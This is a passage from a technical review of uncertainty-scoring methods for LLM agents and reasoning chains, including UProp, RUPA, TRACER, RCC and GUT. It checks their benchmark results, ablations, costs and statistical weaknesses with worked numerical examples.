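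| Model | AgentBench-OS, entropy | AgentBench-OS, UProp | StrategyQA, entropy | StrategyQA, UProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.542 | 0.544 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.623 | 0.604 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.760 | 0.814 | 0.669 | 0.766 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.724 | 0.767 | 0.559 | 0.607 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.573 | 0.617 |
| Average | 0.748 | 0.771 | 0.593 | 0.628 |

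About half of the average gain on each benchmark comes from Gemma 2 27B. For the other four models, the gain averages 0.016 on AgentBench-OS and 0.019 on StrategyQA. Plain entropy beats UProp for Qwen2.5 72B on AgentBench-OS and for GPT-3.5 Turbo on StrategyQA. With a root mean square of the step entropies instead of an average, entropy also scores higher than UProp for GPT-4.1 Nano on StrategyQA (0.551 to 0.544).

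The paper gives no confidence intervals. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a single AUROC near UProp's averages a standard error of about 0.04 on the Linux tasks and 0.05 on StrategyQA. The comparison between two scores is more precise than these errors suggest, because both are tested on the same tasks and their results are averaged over five models. But gains of 0.023 and 0.035 are small enough that a different sample of questions might have erased them.

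Duan and colleagues report that UProp improves AUROC by 2.3% to 11%, meaning gains of 0.023 to 0.110. The range covers both strong and weak baselines. The low end is the average gain over predictive entropy on AgentBench-OS. The high end is the gain on StrategyQA over lexical similarity, which measures how many words the sampled outputs share. A gain of 0.110 over lexical similarity is not very impressive, because its average AUROC on StrategyQA was 0.518, barely above chance.

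The paper also reports AUROCs on HotpotQA for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 2 27B, but only in charts. These show how the scores change as the number of trajectories or samples per step goes from two to ten. UProp had the highest AUROC in most of these settings.

### Removing one part at a time

Duan and colleagues tested the extrinsic and intrinsic parts by removing each in turn on AgentBench-OS. Removing the extrinsic part lowered the AUROC by 0.053 on average, compared with 0.032 for the intrinsic part. They conclude that extrinsic uncertainty is essential.

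The figure of 0.053 probably overstates how much the extrinsic part helps. Without that part, UProp should reduce to an average of the step entropies, which is also what the entropy baseline computes. But it scored 0.718 on average, while the baseline scored 0.748. More than half of the 0.053 therefore seems to come from some other difference between the two methods, perhaps the restriction to trajectories with matching answers.

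The version with only the extrinsic part did fairly well, at 0.740. It is unclear how this version was calculated, because the length normalisation divides by the intrinsic uncertainty. If it just adds up the extrinsic terms, some of its success could come from run length alone. The UProp paper didn't test a baseline that only counts steps. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested one on six interactive environments and found that raw uncertainty scores, including UProp, ranked failures less well on average than the step count.

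Duan and colleagues report that intrinsic uncertainty matters in the first few steps and that extrinsic uncertainty dominates after that. The formula makes this almost inevitable because the extrinsic part at step 8, for example, is a sum over seven earlier steps, while the intrinsic part is a single term.

### Rejecting answers and choosing among ten

Duan and colleagues measure selective prediction by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is the average accuracy of the accepted answers as the system goes from rejecting none to rejecting nearly all. On StrategyQA, UProp averaged 76.4%, compared with 75.1% for predictive entropy.

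These numbers are high partly because the agents were usually right. *GRUET* (2026) points out that a random score has an area equal to the average success rate, which was 73.3% here. UProp thus improved on random rejection by 3.1 percentage points and entropy by 1.8. The benefit was 8.3 points for Gemma 2 27B but only 0.7 for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-4.1 Nano, UProp's area was 68.5% and the success rate was 69.1%, so rejecting answers at random would have worked about as well.

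In another test, the agent attempted each AgentBench-OS task ten times, and Duan and colleagues kept the attempt with the lowest uncertainty. UProp raised the success rate more than the other scores did for both GPT-4.1 Nano and Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers show the results only in a chart, whose scale suggests gains of at most about five percentage points for the first model and three for the second. They don't compare UProp with a majority vote among the ten answers, which would need no uncertainty score.

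### Comparing UProp with SAUP

UProp's AUROCs on StrategyQA, from 0.544 to 0.766, are all below the 0.783 to 0.809 that Zhao and colleagues reported for SAUP on the same dataset. This doesn't show that SAUP is better, because the two papers tested different models on different selections of questions and set up their agents separately. SAUP also learned from labelled examples. Changing only the model moved UProp's AUROC by up to 0.222 on the same questions, which is more than the gap between the two methods' averages.

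A fair comparison of UProp and SAUP requires running both on the same trajectories. *From Sequence to Structure* ran this comparison with six newer models and found the methods nearly tied, with average AUROCs of 0.663 for UProp and 0.666 for its rebuilt version of SAUP.

### The cost of a hundred samples per step

An ordinary run needs one model output per step. UProp needs ten outputs per step in each of ten trajectories, or a hundred outputs per step, in addition to the run that produces the answer. The 144 tasks in AgentBench-OS are expected to take about 1,200 steps in total, or about eight per task, so scoring them all with UProp would take about 120,000 outputs.

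| Method, for a task of eight steps | Model outputs | Runs that act on the environment |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 8 | 1 |
| SAUP with single-output entropy | 8, plus the distance model | 1 |
| Consistency score with three extra runs | 32 | 4 |
| UProp with two trajectories | 168 | 3 |
| UProp with ten trajectories | 808 | 11 |

The difference in computation is smaller than the difference in the number of outputs, because a model can write ten continuations after reading the history once. It still has to read the history about ten times as often as in a single run. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling could cause delays in practice. They tested smaller numbers of samples, but always kept either the number of trajectories or the number of samples per step at ten, so the smallest setting still used 20 outputs per step.

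The extra runs can be a bigger obstacle than the extra outputs, because the agent carries out its chosen action at every step of all ten sampled trajectories. This is harmless in a disposable Linux container, but an agent that books flights would make ten more bookings unless it ran in a realistic simulation. Anyone who can do ten full runs could instead check how often they end in the same answer. This check takes a tenth of the outputs UProp needs, and Duan and colleagues did not include it among their baselines.

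## RUPA and TRACER: methods for longer tool-using tasks

SAUP and UProp count every earlier step in a trajectory towards the score, whether or not the agent used its result. On long tasks, agents discard a lot of what they find. Li and colleagues detected at least one change of search direction in 86.8% of runs on BrowseComp, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. A mistake on an abandoned path wastes time but doesn't make the answer wrong. But a wrong file name that the agent later copies into its final script can make the task fail, even if the twenty steps in between were correct.

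Failures often depend on very few steps. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) took 1,299 failed runs and replaced one step at a time with a corrected version to see whether the run would then succeed. This rescued 555 runs, and in most of them only one or two steps changed the outcome when corrected. On three of the four benchmarks, however, a model predicted the outcome of the changed run, and the agent did not rerun it.

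*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to label how later steps depend on earlier ones. The labels include "no_influence" for a step that the earlier one didn't affect, "dead_end" for a result that nothing later uses, and "correction" for a step that undoes a mistake. FALAT uses these labels to discard errors that never reached the final answer. It works only on runs that have already failed, and even its best versions found the decisive step in just 46.0% of algorithm-generated trajectories and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones.

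### RUPA's graph of events

RUPA (Relational Uncertainty Propagation for Agents) tries to account for dependencies while the agent is still working. Ma, Cao and colleagues introduced it in August 2026 in *From Sequence to Structure*. RUPA represents each event in the trajectory (a user instruction, a piece of reasoning, a tool call or an observation) as a node in a graph. It then connects the current step to earlier events, using seven kinds of link.

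| Link | What RUPA looks for | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | the event just before the current step | 0.35 |
| Latest | the most recent observation or user instruction | 0.75 |
| Repetition | very similar reasoning or tool use | 0.95 |
| Feedback | an empty observation, or words such as "error" or "timeout" | 0.85 |
| Progression | words such as "next", "therefore" or "verify" | 0.65 |
| Parallel | words such as "instead", "another" or "try" | 0.45 |
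| Goal alignment | similarity between the step and the task | a separate term |

Every node also has a local uncertainty. RUPA uses predictive entropy for the agent's own steps. For the environment, it uses visible signs of trouble, such as a failed command, an empty response or conflicting feedback. The paper doesn't explain how RUPA turns these signs into numbers.

The links are based on wording and similarity, which are only rough evidence that one step used another's result. Suppose an agent misreads a port number at step 3 and types it into a configuration file at step 12. RUPA looks back only five steps by default, so it would not link the two directly. A log line that reads "finished without error" contains a cue word for a feedback link, even though it reports no error. FALAT had a language model read the whole run and still achieved only modest accuracy, which suggests that word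 matching will miss many real dependencies.

### Three nodes by hand

A link of type $\tau$ from event $i$ to the current step $t$ has the weight

$$w_{it} = \rho_\tau\, r_{it}\, 0.8^{\,\text{age}(i,t)-1}$$

where $r_{it}$ is the strength and the last factor discounts older events. The coefficient $\rho_\tau$ averages 1 over the link types, and is higher for types whose strength varies more across a set of training trajectories. With $P_i$ for the uncertainty stored at event $i$, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, RUPA computes

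$$G_t = \frac{\sum_i w_{it}\,(P_i + Q_t)}{\sum_i w_{it}}, \qquad m_t = \frac{\sum_{k<t} 0.75^{\,t-k} P_k}{\sum_{k<t} 0.75^{\,t-k}}, \qquad R_t = U_t + 0.7\,G_t + 0.3\,m_t$$

$G_t$ is the uncertainty passed through the links. $Q_t$ is one minus the similarity between the step and the task. The "momentum" $m_t$ is an average over all earlier events, linked or not, and $U_t$ is the step's own uncertainty. The result $R_t$ is stored as the uncertainty passed to later steps.

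Suppose an agent runs a command (event 1, stored uncertainty 0.2), gets an error message (event 2, stored uncertainty 0.8), and confidently runs the same command again (event 3, entropy 0.1). The similarity between event 3 and the task is 0.6, so $Q_3$ is 0.4. For all links, $\rho$ is 1.

- The feedback link to event 2 has a weight of 0.85. The repetition link to event 1 has a weight of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.
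- The weighted average of the stored uncertainties is (0.85 × 0.8 + 0.76 × 0.2) / 1.61 = 0.517. Adding $Q_3$ gives $G_3$ = 0.917.
- The momentum is (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.5625 × 0.2) / 1.3125 = 0.543.
- The score is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.917 + 0.3 × 0.543 = 0.905.

Entropy alone would have scored this step at 0.1, so RUPA does flag it. But if the agent had tried a different command, with the same entropy and similarity to the task, the link to event 1 would have been a parallel link with a weight of 0.36, and the score would have been 0.978. RUPA would score the new approach as riskier than repeating the one that just failed. This happens because $G_t$ is an average, so a strong link to a confident event pulls the score down. If a step has only one link, the link's weight cancels out.

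The default settings also make scores grow as a run goes on. With an entropy of 0.1 and a $Q$ of 0.4 at every step, each new score is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.38 above a weighted average of the earlier ones, however well the agent is doing. The growth would level off if environment nodes stored only their local uncertainty, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they do, and it doesn't mention a cap. RUPA also has no equivalent of FALAT's "correction" label, so fixing a mistake doesn't remove the uncertainty it caused.

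An uncertainty score that grows with the length of a run can help rank runs of different tasks, but it could make comparisons between attempts at the same task less accurate. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) looked at 416 coding tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, and the successful agents took more steps on average.

RUPA combines the step scores into one number for a complete run, but the paper doesn't describe how. The method can make a large difference. Bouchard and Chauhan found that, for one score on a set of customer-service tasks, changing only how the steps were combined lowered the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.228.

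### TRACER's worst-moment score

Agents can fail without passing on wrong information, for example when they keep pursuing the same unresolved objective and make no progress. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a separate graph for these loops. TRACER, which Tayebati and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, scores such repetition directly.

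TRACER scores the turns of both the agent and the user. It measures surprisal, which is the length-normalised entropy of a message without its predictable structural tokens. It also measures how closely a turn repeats earlier ones ($D_a$) and how badly an action fits the observation that followed ($D_o$). The risk of an agent's step is the largest of the three:

$$r_t = \max\{U_t,\ \alpha D_a(t),\ \beta D_o(t)\}$$

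For the user's turns, TRACER takes the larger of the surprisal and a weighted gap between the user's action and its result. It then combines the step risks into

$$\text{TRACER} = (1-w)\,\text{TM}_k + w \max_t r_t$$

where $\text{TM}_k$ is the mean of the riskiest fraction $k$ of the steps.

Suppose a ten-step run has nine steps with a risk of 0.3 and one with 0.8, and that $k$ is 0.2 and $w$ is 0.5. The two riskiest steps average 0.55, so the score is 0.675. In a fifty-step run with one bad step, the score falls to 0.575, which is still well above the 0.3 of the other steps, whereas the root mean square that SAUP uses falls from 0.381 to 0.318. But longer runs have more chances of a false alarm. If each step has a 5% chance of a meaningless spike, the chance of at least one is 40% in a ten-step run and 92% in a fifty-step run.

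Tayebati and colleagues tested TRACER on τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark with 50 airline, 115 retail and 114 telecom tasks. Another language model plays the customer. TRACER had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of three models and three domains. Its AUROC averaged 0.726, compared with 0.614 for the best baseline in each combination, and the gains ranged from 0.040 to 0.201. The "up to 37.1%" improvement in the abstract is the relative change from 0.541 to 0.742.

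The semantic entropy baseline looks odd. In eight of the nine combinations, its AUROC is 0.002 or 0.003 above the higher of the AUROCs for normalised entropy and self-reported confidence. A score computed independently from repeated samples would be very unlikely to match the other two so closely. The agents also ran at temperature 0, which leaves almost no variation to sample. The baseline may be some combination of the other two scores.

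Including the signals mattered more than combining them by taking the maximum. Adding them together gave an average AUROC of 0.702, only 0.024 lower than the maximum did. Using only the agent's side of the conversation gave 0.648, and using only the user's side gave 0.599. The user-side result may not apply to real customers, because TRACER uses the simulated customer's token probabilities, which aren't available for messages written by people.

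Tayebati and colleagues also report that, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, TRACER crossed its alarm threshold in the first fifth of the run for 97.3% of failed retail tasks and 97.4% of failed telecom tasks. They don't report how many successful runs also set off the alarm, and a score that flagged every run at the first step would catch every failure. TRACER's AUROC on the retail tasks with this model was 0.673. At that AUROC, if the scores of failed and successful runs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 97.3% of failures would also flag about 90% of successes.

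### RUPA's results with six open models

Ma and colleagues tested RUPA on τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 and GAIA. In Terminal-Bench 2, agents carry out tasks on a command line. GAIA's questions, written for general assistants, can require browsing and other tools. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Strongest baseline | RUPA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.608 (TRACER) | 0.656 | 0.048 |
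| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.629 (TRACER) | 0.645 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.761 (SAUP) | 0.780 | 0.019 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.842 (SAUP) | 0.861 | 0.019 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.567 (UProp) | 0.577 | 0.010 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.694 (TRACER) | 0.718 | 0.024 |

RUPA leads for every model, but usually by about 0.02 in AUROC, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. If each of the 279 τ²-bench tasks ran once and half failed, an AUROC of 0.68 would have a standard error of about 0.03, though six gains in the same direction are some evidence of a real advantage. RUPA had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 18 combinations of benchmark and model in the paper's table, although Ma and colleagues write that it was best on all benchmarks and model families. On τ²-bench with GPT-oss-120B, UProp scored 0.716 and RUPA scored 0.577.

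The choice of model affected the results far more than the choice of method. The same RUPA formula scored 0.861 on average for Gemma 4 31B and 0.577 for GPT-oss-120B. On Terminal-Bench 2, its AUROC for GPT-oss-120B was 0.500, equivalent to chance.

### Scoring unfinished runs

To test early detection, Ma and colleagues cut off MiniMax-M2.7's runs on GAIA and Terminal-Bench 2 after a fixed number of steps or a fixed percentage of the run. RUPA ranked failures better than the other methods, especially when given only a small or moderate part of the run. The paper reports these results only in charts and only for this model. The fixed-step tests are more relevant because nobody knows what percentage of a run is complete until it ends.

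*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team from SAUP's) reports human annotations of 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench. The decisive error had occurred by step 7 in half of the runs, half were past recovery by about step 12, and half showed visible evidence of failure by about step 16. RUPA's environment nodes depend on visible evidence such as error messages, so in many runs they would react only when it was too late to recover. Its entropy and goal-alignment terms could react sooner.

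### Choosing among candidate actions

Ma and colleagues also used the scores to choose the agent's actions. At each step, the agent proposed several actions and carried out the one with the lowest uncertainty. The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed when the agent chose at random, by the best competing score, and by RUPA.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2: random | best other | RUPA | GAIA: random | best other | RUPA |
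|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.5 | 15.0 | 21.3 | 26.1 | 28.2 | 29.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.2 | 14.9 | 21.3 | 17.5 | 22.9 | 24.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 7.9 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 12.7 | 18.8 | 24.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 22.5 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 28.4 | 31.6 | 33.9 |

This is RUPA's most interesting result for practical use. Choosing with RUPA completed, on average, 9 percentage points more of the Terminal-Bench 2 tasks than choosing at random, and 7 points more of the GAIA tasks. It beat the best competing score by 4 points on Terminal-Bench 2 and 3 points on GAIA. Terminal-Bench 2 has only 89 tasks, so MiniMax-M2.7's rise from 25.9% to 27.0% amounts to one more task completed. The experiment did not include UProp.

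It is less clear that propagation caused the improvement. All the candidates at a step share the same history, so they have the same momentum term and can differ only in their own entropy, their similarity to the task and the links they form. That may explain why GPT-oss-120B completed two and a half times as many Terminal-Bench 2 tasks with RUPA as with random choice, even though RUPA ranked the model's finished runs no better than chance. Adding task similarity to entropy, without a graph, might produce much of the same gain, but Ma and colleagues didn't test this.

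### Propagation or a detector for bad behaviour?

The removal tests used MiniMax-M2.7 and all three benchmarks.

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full RUPA | 0.718 |
| Half of the links removed | 0.705 |
| No propagation | 0.689 |
| Random links | 0.681 |
| No graph | 0.678 |
| Entropy alone | 0.666 |

Propagation accounts for 0.029 of RUPA's 0.052 advantage over entropy. RUPA does about as well with random links as with no graph, so it seems to matter which events it connects. Without the graph or without propagation, RUPA would have scored below TRACER's 0.694.

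The area under the precision-recall curve in the same test is harder to believe. This metric, which measures what share of flagged runs are true positives at different thresholds, falls from 0.805 to 0.654 when half of the links are removed, although the AUROC barely changes. Plain entropy scores 0.749. The metric depends on which outcome counts as positive, so the team may have caused the drop by treating failures as positives in one calculation and successes in the other.

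Nobody removed the repetition links or the error signals separately, so their contribution is unknown, but indirect evidence suggests it's large. Among MiniMax-M2.7's GAIA runs with similarly low entropy, RUPA reached an AUROC of about 0.85. The model's own token-level uncertainty can hardly have separated those runs, so the information must have come mostly from error messages, repetition and similarity to the task. The same is probably true of TRACER. Its tuned settings give a large weight to the gap between action and observation, and when that gap is the largest of the three signals, surprisal doesn't affect the maximum.

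A detector for bad behaviour could be as useful as an uncertainty score, but its signals need checking against successful runs. Ma and colleagues report an average repetition score of 0.981 at the highest-risk step of failed runs and give no figure for successful ones. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run succeeded. If that holds more widely, a retry alone is a poor predictor of the outcome.

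### How the developers set the weights

Tayebati and colleagues chose TRACER's five parameters by searching a grid for the values that best separated failed from successful runs. They report tuning on held-out validation episodes but don't give the size of the split. The airline domain has only 50 tasks. Normalised entropy and self-reported confidence have no parameters to fit to outcomes, so part of TRACER's lead over them may come from tuning on labelled data.

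Ma and colleagues state that they set RUPA's parameters from unlabelled training runs, used no test labels, and kept the values fixed across models and benchmarks. The formula for $\rho$ is consistent with this, since it uses only how much each link type varies. But the paper gives no rule that would produce the strengths in the first table, such as 0.95 for repetition or 0.45 for parallel links. Before presenting the method, the team also examined failed τ²-bench runs by Qwen3.5-27B and found a lot of repetition. They then gave repetition the highest strength, and Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gain. Outcomes from a test benchmark may therefore have shaped the design even if no one fitted a parameter to them. That wouldn't fully explain this model's gain, which was just as large on Terminal-Bench 2.

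RUPA's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall at one alarm threshold, use whichever threshold worked best on the test runs. An operator would have to choose a threshold beforehand and would probably get lower scores. AUROC avoids this problem because it is calculated across all thresholds.

### The same baseline in different hands

Ma and colleagues scored the same trajectories with every method, so easier tasks can't explain RUPA's lead. But the comparison can't show that the competing methods performed at their best. The team used rebuilt versions of SAUP and UProp. They used the released code for TRACER, but it is unclear whether they refitted its weights for the new models and tasks.

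Tayebati and colleagues found that TRACER led SAUP by an average of 0.162 on τ²-bench. When Ma and colleagues ran both methods on the same benchmark with other models, TRACER averaged 0.662 and SAUP 0.664. The change of models could explain some of the difference, but a lead that large should not have disappeared if it came from the method alone.

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents another competing method, adapted TRACER to question answering and mathematics, where it did even worse. TRACER's AUROC averaged 0.478 over eight combinations of model and dataset, and ranged from 0.310 to 0.540. Those tasks had no customer and little tool use, so the signals that TRACER relies on most were largely missing.

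## Tracking confidence along a written chain of thought

A model that only writes out its reasoning gets no error messages, search results or replies from a user, so any sign that the reasoning is going wrong has to come from its text and token probabilities. It also takes no actions that would mark where one step ends and the next begins.

### Cutting a response into steps

Researchers usually split a chain of thought into steps by asking the model to label them, or by cutting the text at sentences or blank lines. Asking for labels loses some data. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, asked four models for numbered steps with a confidence after each one, and discarded between 7% and 17% of the responses for breaking the format.

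Dividing a response into steps helps because an average over the whole response can hide an uncertain step. Suppose a response has 500 tokens, of which 490 have an uncertainty of 0.05 and ten have 2.0. The average is 0.089, only slightly above the 0.05 it would be without the ten uncertain tokens. If those ten tokens all fall in one step of 50 tokens, that step averages 0.44 and stands out.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that only a minority of tokens in a chain of thought have high entropy, and that these often occur where the reasoning could branch. Even a single step may be too long to average entropy over. *ARES* (2025) found that windows of four to eight tokens were best for locating critical points in the reasoning. Single tokens were too noisy, and windows of 16 to 32 tokens diluted the signal.

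### Recurrent Confidence Chain

Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, keep a running confidence and update it at every step. Their method, RCC, needs one response and its token probabilities, with no extra samples. It first decides which tokens in a step matter, by comparing them with the tokens of the step before:

$$a_{jk} = \underset{k}{\text{softmax}}\left(\frac{x_j \cdot x_k}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad r_j = \sum_{k:\, a_{jk} > 0.5} c_k$$

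Here $x_j$ is the vector that represents token $j$ of the previous step, $x_k$ the vector for token $k$ of the current step, $d$ the length of the vectors, and $c_k$ the probability the model gave to token $k$. For the first step, the question takes the place of the previous step. The step confidence $q_i$ is the average of all the $r_j$ that are not zero. The running confidence $p_i$ is then

$$p_1 = q_1, \qquad p_i = \delta q_i + (1-\delta)\,p_{i-1}$$

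where the propagation weight $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the newest step counts. The last $p_i$ is the confidence in the answer.

The links are meant to filter out filler words. The weights $a_{jk}$ for one earlier token add up to 1, so at most one of them can exceed 0.5. Each earlier token therefore links to one later token or none, and $r_j$ is the probability of that one token. If no token in a step gets a link, the formula divides zero by zero, and Mao and Venkat don't explain what RCC does then. The links only select tokens, and confidence passes between steps entirely through the update of $p_i$.

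### Three steps by hand

Suppose the second step of a solution has ten tokens. Eight are filler with a probability of 0.99, one has 0.90, and the number that the step computes has 0.60. Their plain average is 0.94. Two tokens in the first step are linked to the number and one is linked to the token at 0.90, so $q_2$ is (0.60 + 0.60 + 0.90)/3 = 0.70. Let the other two steps have confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, and let $\delta$ be 0.4.

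- After step 1, the running confidence is 0.95.
- After step 2, it is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.85.
- After step 3, it is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.87.

The filter works well here because it shows a low confidence that the plain average hid. The update is less convincing, because confidence rises again at step 3 even though that step may build on a wrong number. If the step confidences were calibrated and all three steps had to be right, the chance of success would be at most 0.70. RCC's result is a weighted average of the step confidences, so it can never be lower than the lowest of them.

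In RCC, the influence of early steps also fades as the chain grows. The first of $n$ steps has a weight of $(1-\delta)^{n-1}$, which with $\delta$ = 0.4 is 0.36 for three steps and 0.01 for ten. If the first of ten steps has a confidence of 0.30 and the rest have 0.95, the final confidence is 0.94 with $\delta$ = 0.4 and 0.86 with $\delta$ = 0.2. This fading is odd for a method that Mao and Venkat motivate with models that sound sure in late steps despite early errors. Splitting the same text into more steps also makes the early part fade faster.

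### RCC on mathematics and causal questions

Mao and Venkat tested RCC with Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B on mathematics questions from the GAOKAO, China's college entrance exam, and on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect. They measured calibration error and negative log-likelihood, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability a score gave to the actual outcome. Confident mistakes raise negative log-likelihood a lot, and always stating 50% gives 0.693. The table lists negative log-likelihood first, then calibration error, and lower is better for both.

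| Method | GAOKAO, Qwen3 | CLadder, Qwen3 | GAOKAO, Gemma 3 | CLadder, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.558 / 0.140 | 0.552 / 0.126 | 0.560 / 0.143 | 0.494 / 0.113 |
| Stated confidence | 3.533 / 0.169 | 4.957 / 0.176 | 2.704 / 0.166 | 1.340 / 0.127 |
| Self-consistency | 1.573 / 0.122 | 3.763 / 0.114 | 1.163 / 0.137 | 2.109 / 0.153 |
| SAR (weights tokens by relevance) | 0.932 / 0.139 | 1.008 / 0.082 | 0.594 / 0.095 | 0.465 / 0.133 |
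| UQAC (selects tokens by attention) | 0.729 / 0.101 | 2.271 / 0.064 | 0.503 / 0.134 | 0.933 / 0.101 |
| RCC | 0.445 / 0.036 | 0.549 / 0.051 | 0.484 / 0.051 | 0.530 / 0.110 |

RCC is best by both measures in three of the four columns and by neither on CLadder with Gemma. Stated confidence and self-consistency do worse than a constant 50% on log-likelihood in every column, so the plain average is a stronger baseline. On CLadder with Qwen, RCC's calibration error was less than half the plain average's, but its log-likelihood was almost the same. Better calibration should normally lower both, so RCC may have been slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones there.

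The paper reports no AUROC, so it is unclear how well RCC ranks answers. It doesn't report the models' accuracy either. If Qwen got 84% of the GAOKAO questions right, giving every answer a score of 0.84 would produce a calibration error of zero and a log-likelihood of 0.440, slightly better than RCC's. Mao and Venkat found that $\delta$ usually worked best between 0.2 and 0.6, but they don't describe using separate questions to tune it. Choosing $\delta$ on the test questions would make the results look better than they should, especially for calibration.

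### GUT's graph of sampled reasoning

RCC uses only one response, so it can't show whether the model would have reasoned differently on another try. *GUT* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) samples ten chains of thought for each problem and combines them into a graph, where each step is a node that points to the next step in its chain. It then merges steps from different chains that mean the same thing, using the same kind of check as semantic entropy. The graph shrinks to a single path if the model always reasons in the same way, and has many branches if the model keeps producing new approaches and answers.

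Each step also gets an uncertainty from its token probabilities. In the default version, the score of a token is

$$U(t) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \log \pi(v \mid h)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $\pi(v \mid h)$ the probability of token $v$ after the text $h$. The score is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. GUT averages it over windows of six tokens and then keeps only the most uncertain 3% of the windows in a step, which for a 40-token step means one window. Merged steps share their average. As printed, the score is always negative, so extra branches would lower the total. The scores that Liang and colleagues report for whole graphs are positive, so their implementation presumably rescales it.

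GUT offers three ways to turn the graph into one number. The width score adds up the uncertainties at the level with the most nodes, and the height score adds them up along the longest path. The propagation score treats the graph as a neural network:

$$z_v = \phi\left(U(v) + 0.2 \sum_{u \to v} z_u\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is an activation function and the sum runs over the steps that lead to $v$. All the final answers point to an extra node with no uncertainty of its own, and the value at that node is the score.

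Suppose every node has a rescaled uncertainty of 0.2 and $\phi$ leaves positive numbers unchanged. If all ten chains merge into one path of two steps and an answer, the score is 0.050. If they form four separate paths to four answers, it is 0.198. Of the 0.050, the answer node contributes 0.040 and the first step only 0.0016, because each link shrinks a contribution to a fifth. Unless many paths lead on from a step, its uncertainty has little effect on the score. The propagation score is therefore close to a count of different final answers, much like a consistency score. This fits the removal tests, in which leaving out the merging damaged the propagation score far more than leaving out the step uncertainties.

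Liang and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on three mathematics sets (GSM8K, MATH-500 and 128 competition problems), FOLIO for logic and MMLU-Pro for general knowledge. With Qwen3-4B, the propagation score reached an AUROC of 0.866 on GSM8K, 0.801 on MATH-500 and 0.895 on the competition problems. On GSM8K, the width score reached 0.817 and the height score 0.714. Across all models and datasets, they report an average AUROC improvement of 13.33% over the best of 45 other methods.

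Many of the 45 methods compared have AUROCs far below 0.5 on GSM8K, yet do well on the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much accuracy improves as the most uncertain answers are rejected. One measure of contradiction between sampled answers has an AUROC of 0.254 but the highest rejection ratio of any competitor, 0.608. Its sign was probably reversed in the AUROC calculation. With the sign corrected, its AUROC would be 0.746, and GUT's lead on GSM8K would shrink from 0.212 to 0.120. The rejection ratio is more reliable here, and GUT still leads clearly on it, with 0.817. But the 45 methods don't include the simplest one, the share of the ten chains that end in the same answer. Given how the propagation score works, this simple method might do nearly as well as GUT.

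### Does longer reasoning improve calibration?

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, which gives them more chances both to catch a mistake and to reason their way into one. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, all from the winter of 2024–25. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers.

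Mei and colleagues then varied the amount of reasoning for Claude and o3-mini. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little and the calibration error grew. On questions that a model got wrong at every effort level, the calibration error is the average stated confidence, which rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

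These results mostly fit the simple explanation that the models state high confidence regardless of their accuracy, so calibration improves when accuracy rises. If a model always states 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, its calibration error halves, even though its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When extra reasoning can't supply a missing fact, confidence rises but accuracy doesn't.

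Other studies disagree on whether longer reasoning improves calibration. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer chains lowered confidence and improved calibration on tasks with several correct solutions, where a short chain tends to stop too early. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting worse calibrated than simpler models on forecasting questions, but comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, by Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), argues that long reasoning causes overconfidence, but its figures contradict each other. It reports that the calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B falls to 0.015 with the most reasoning, while average confidence exceeds accuracy by more than 0.25, and a calibration error can't be smaller than that gap.

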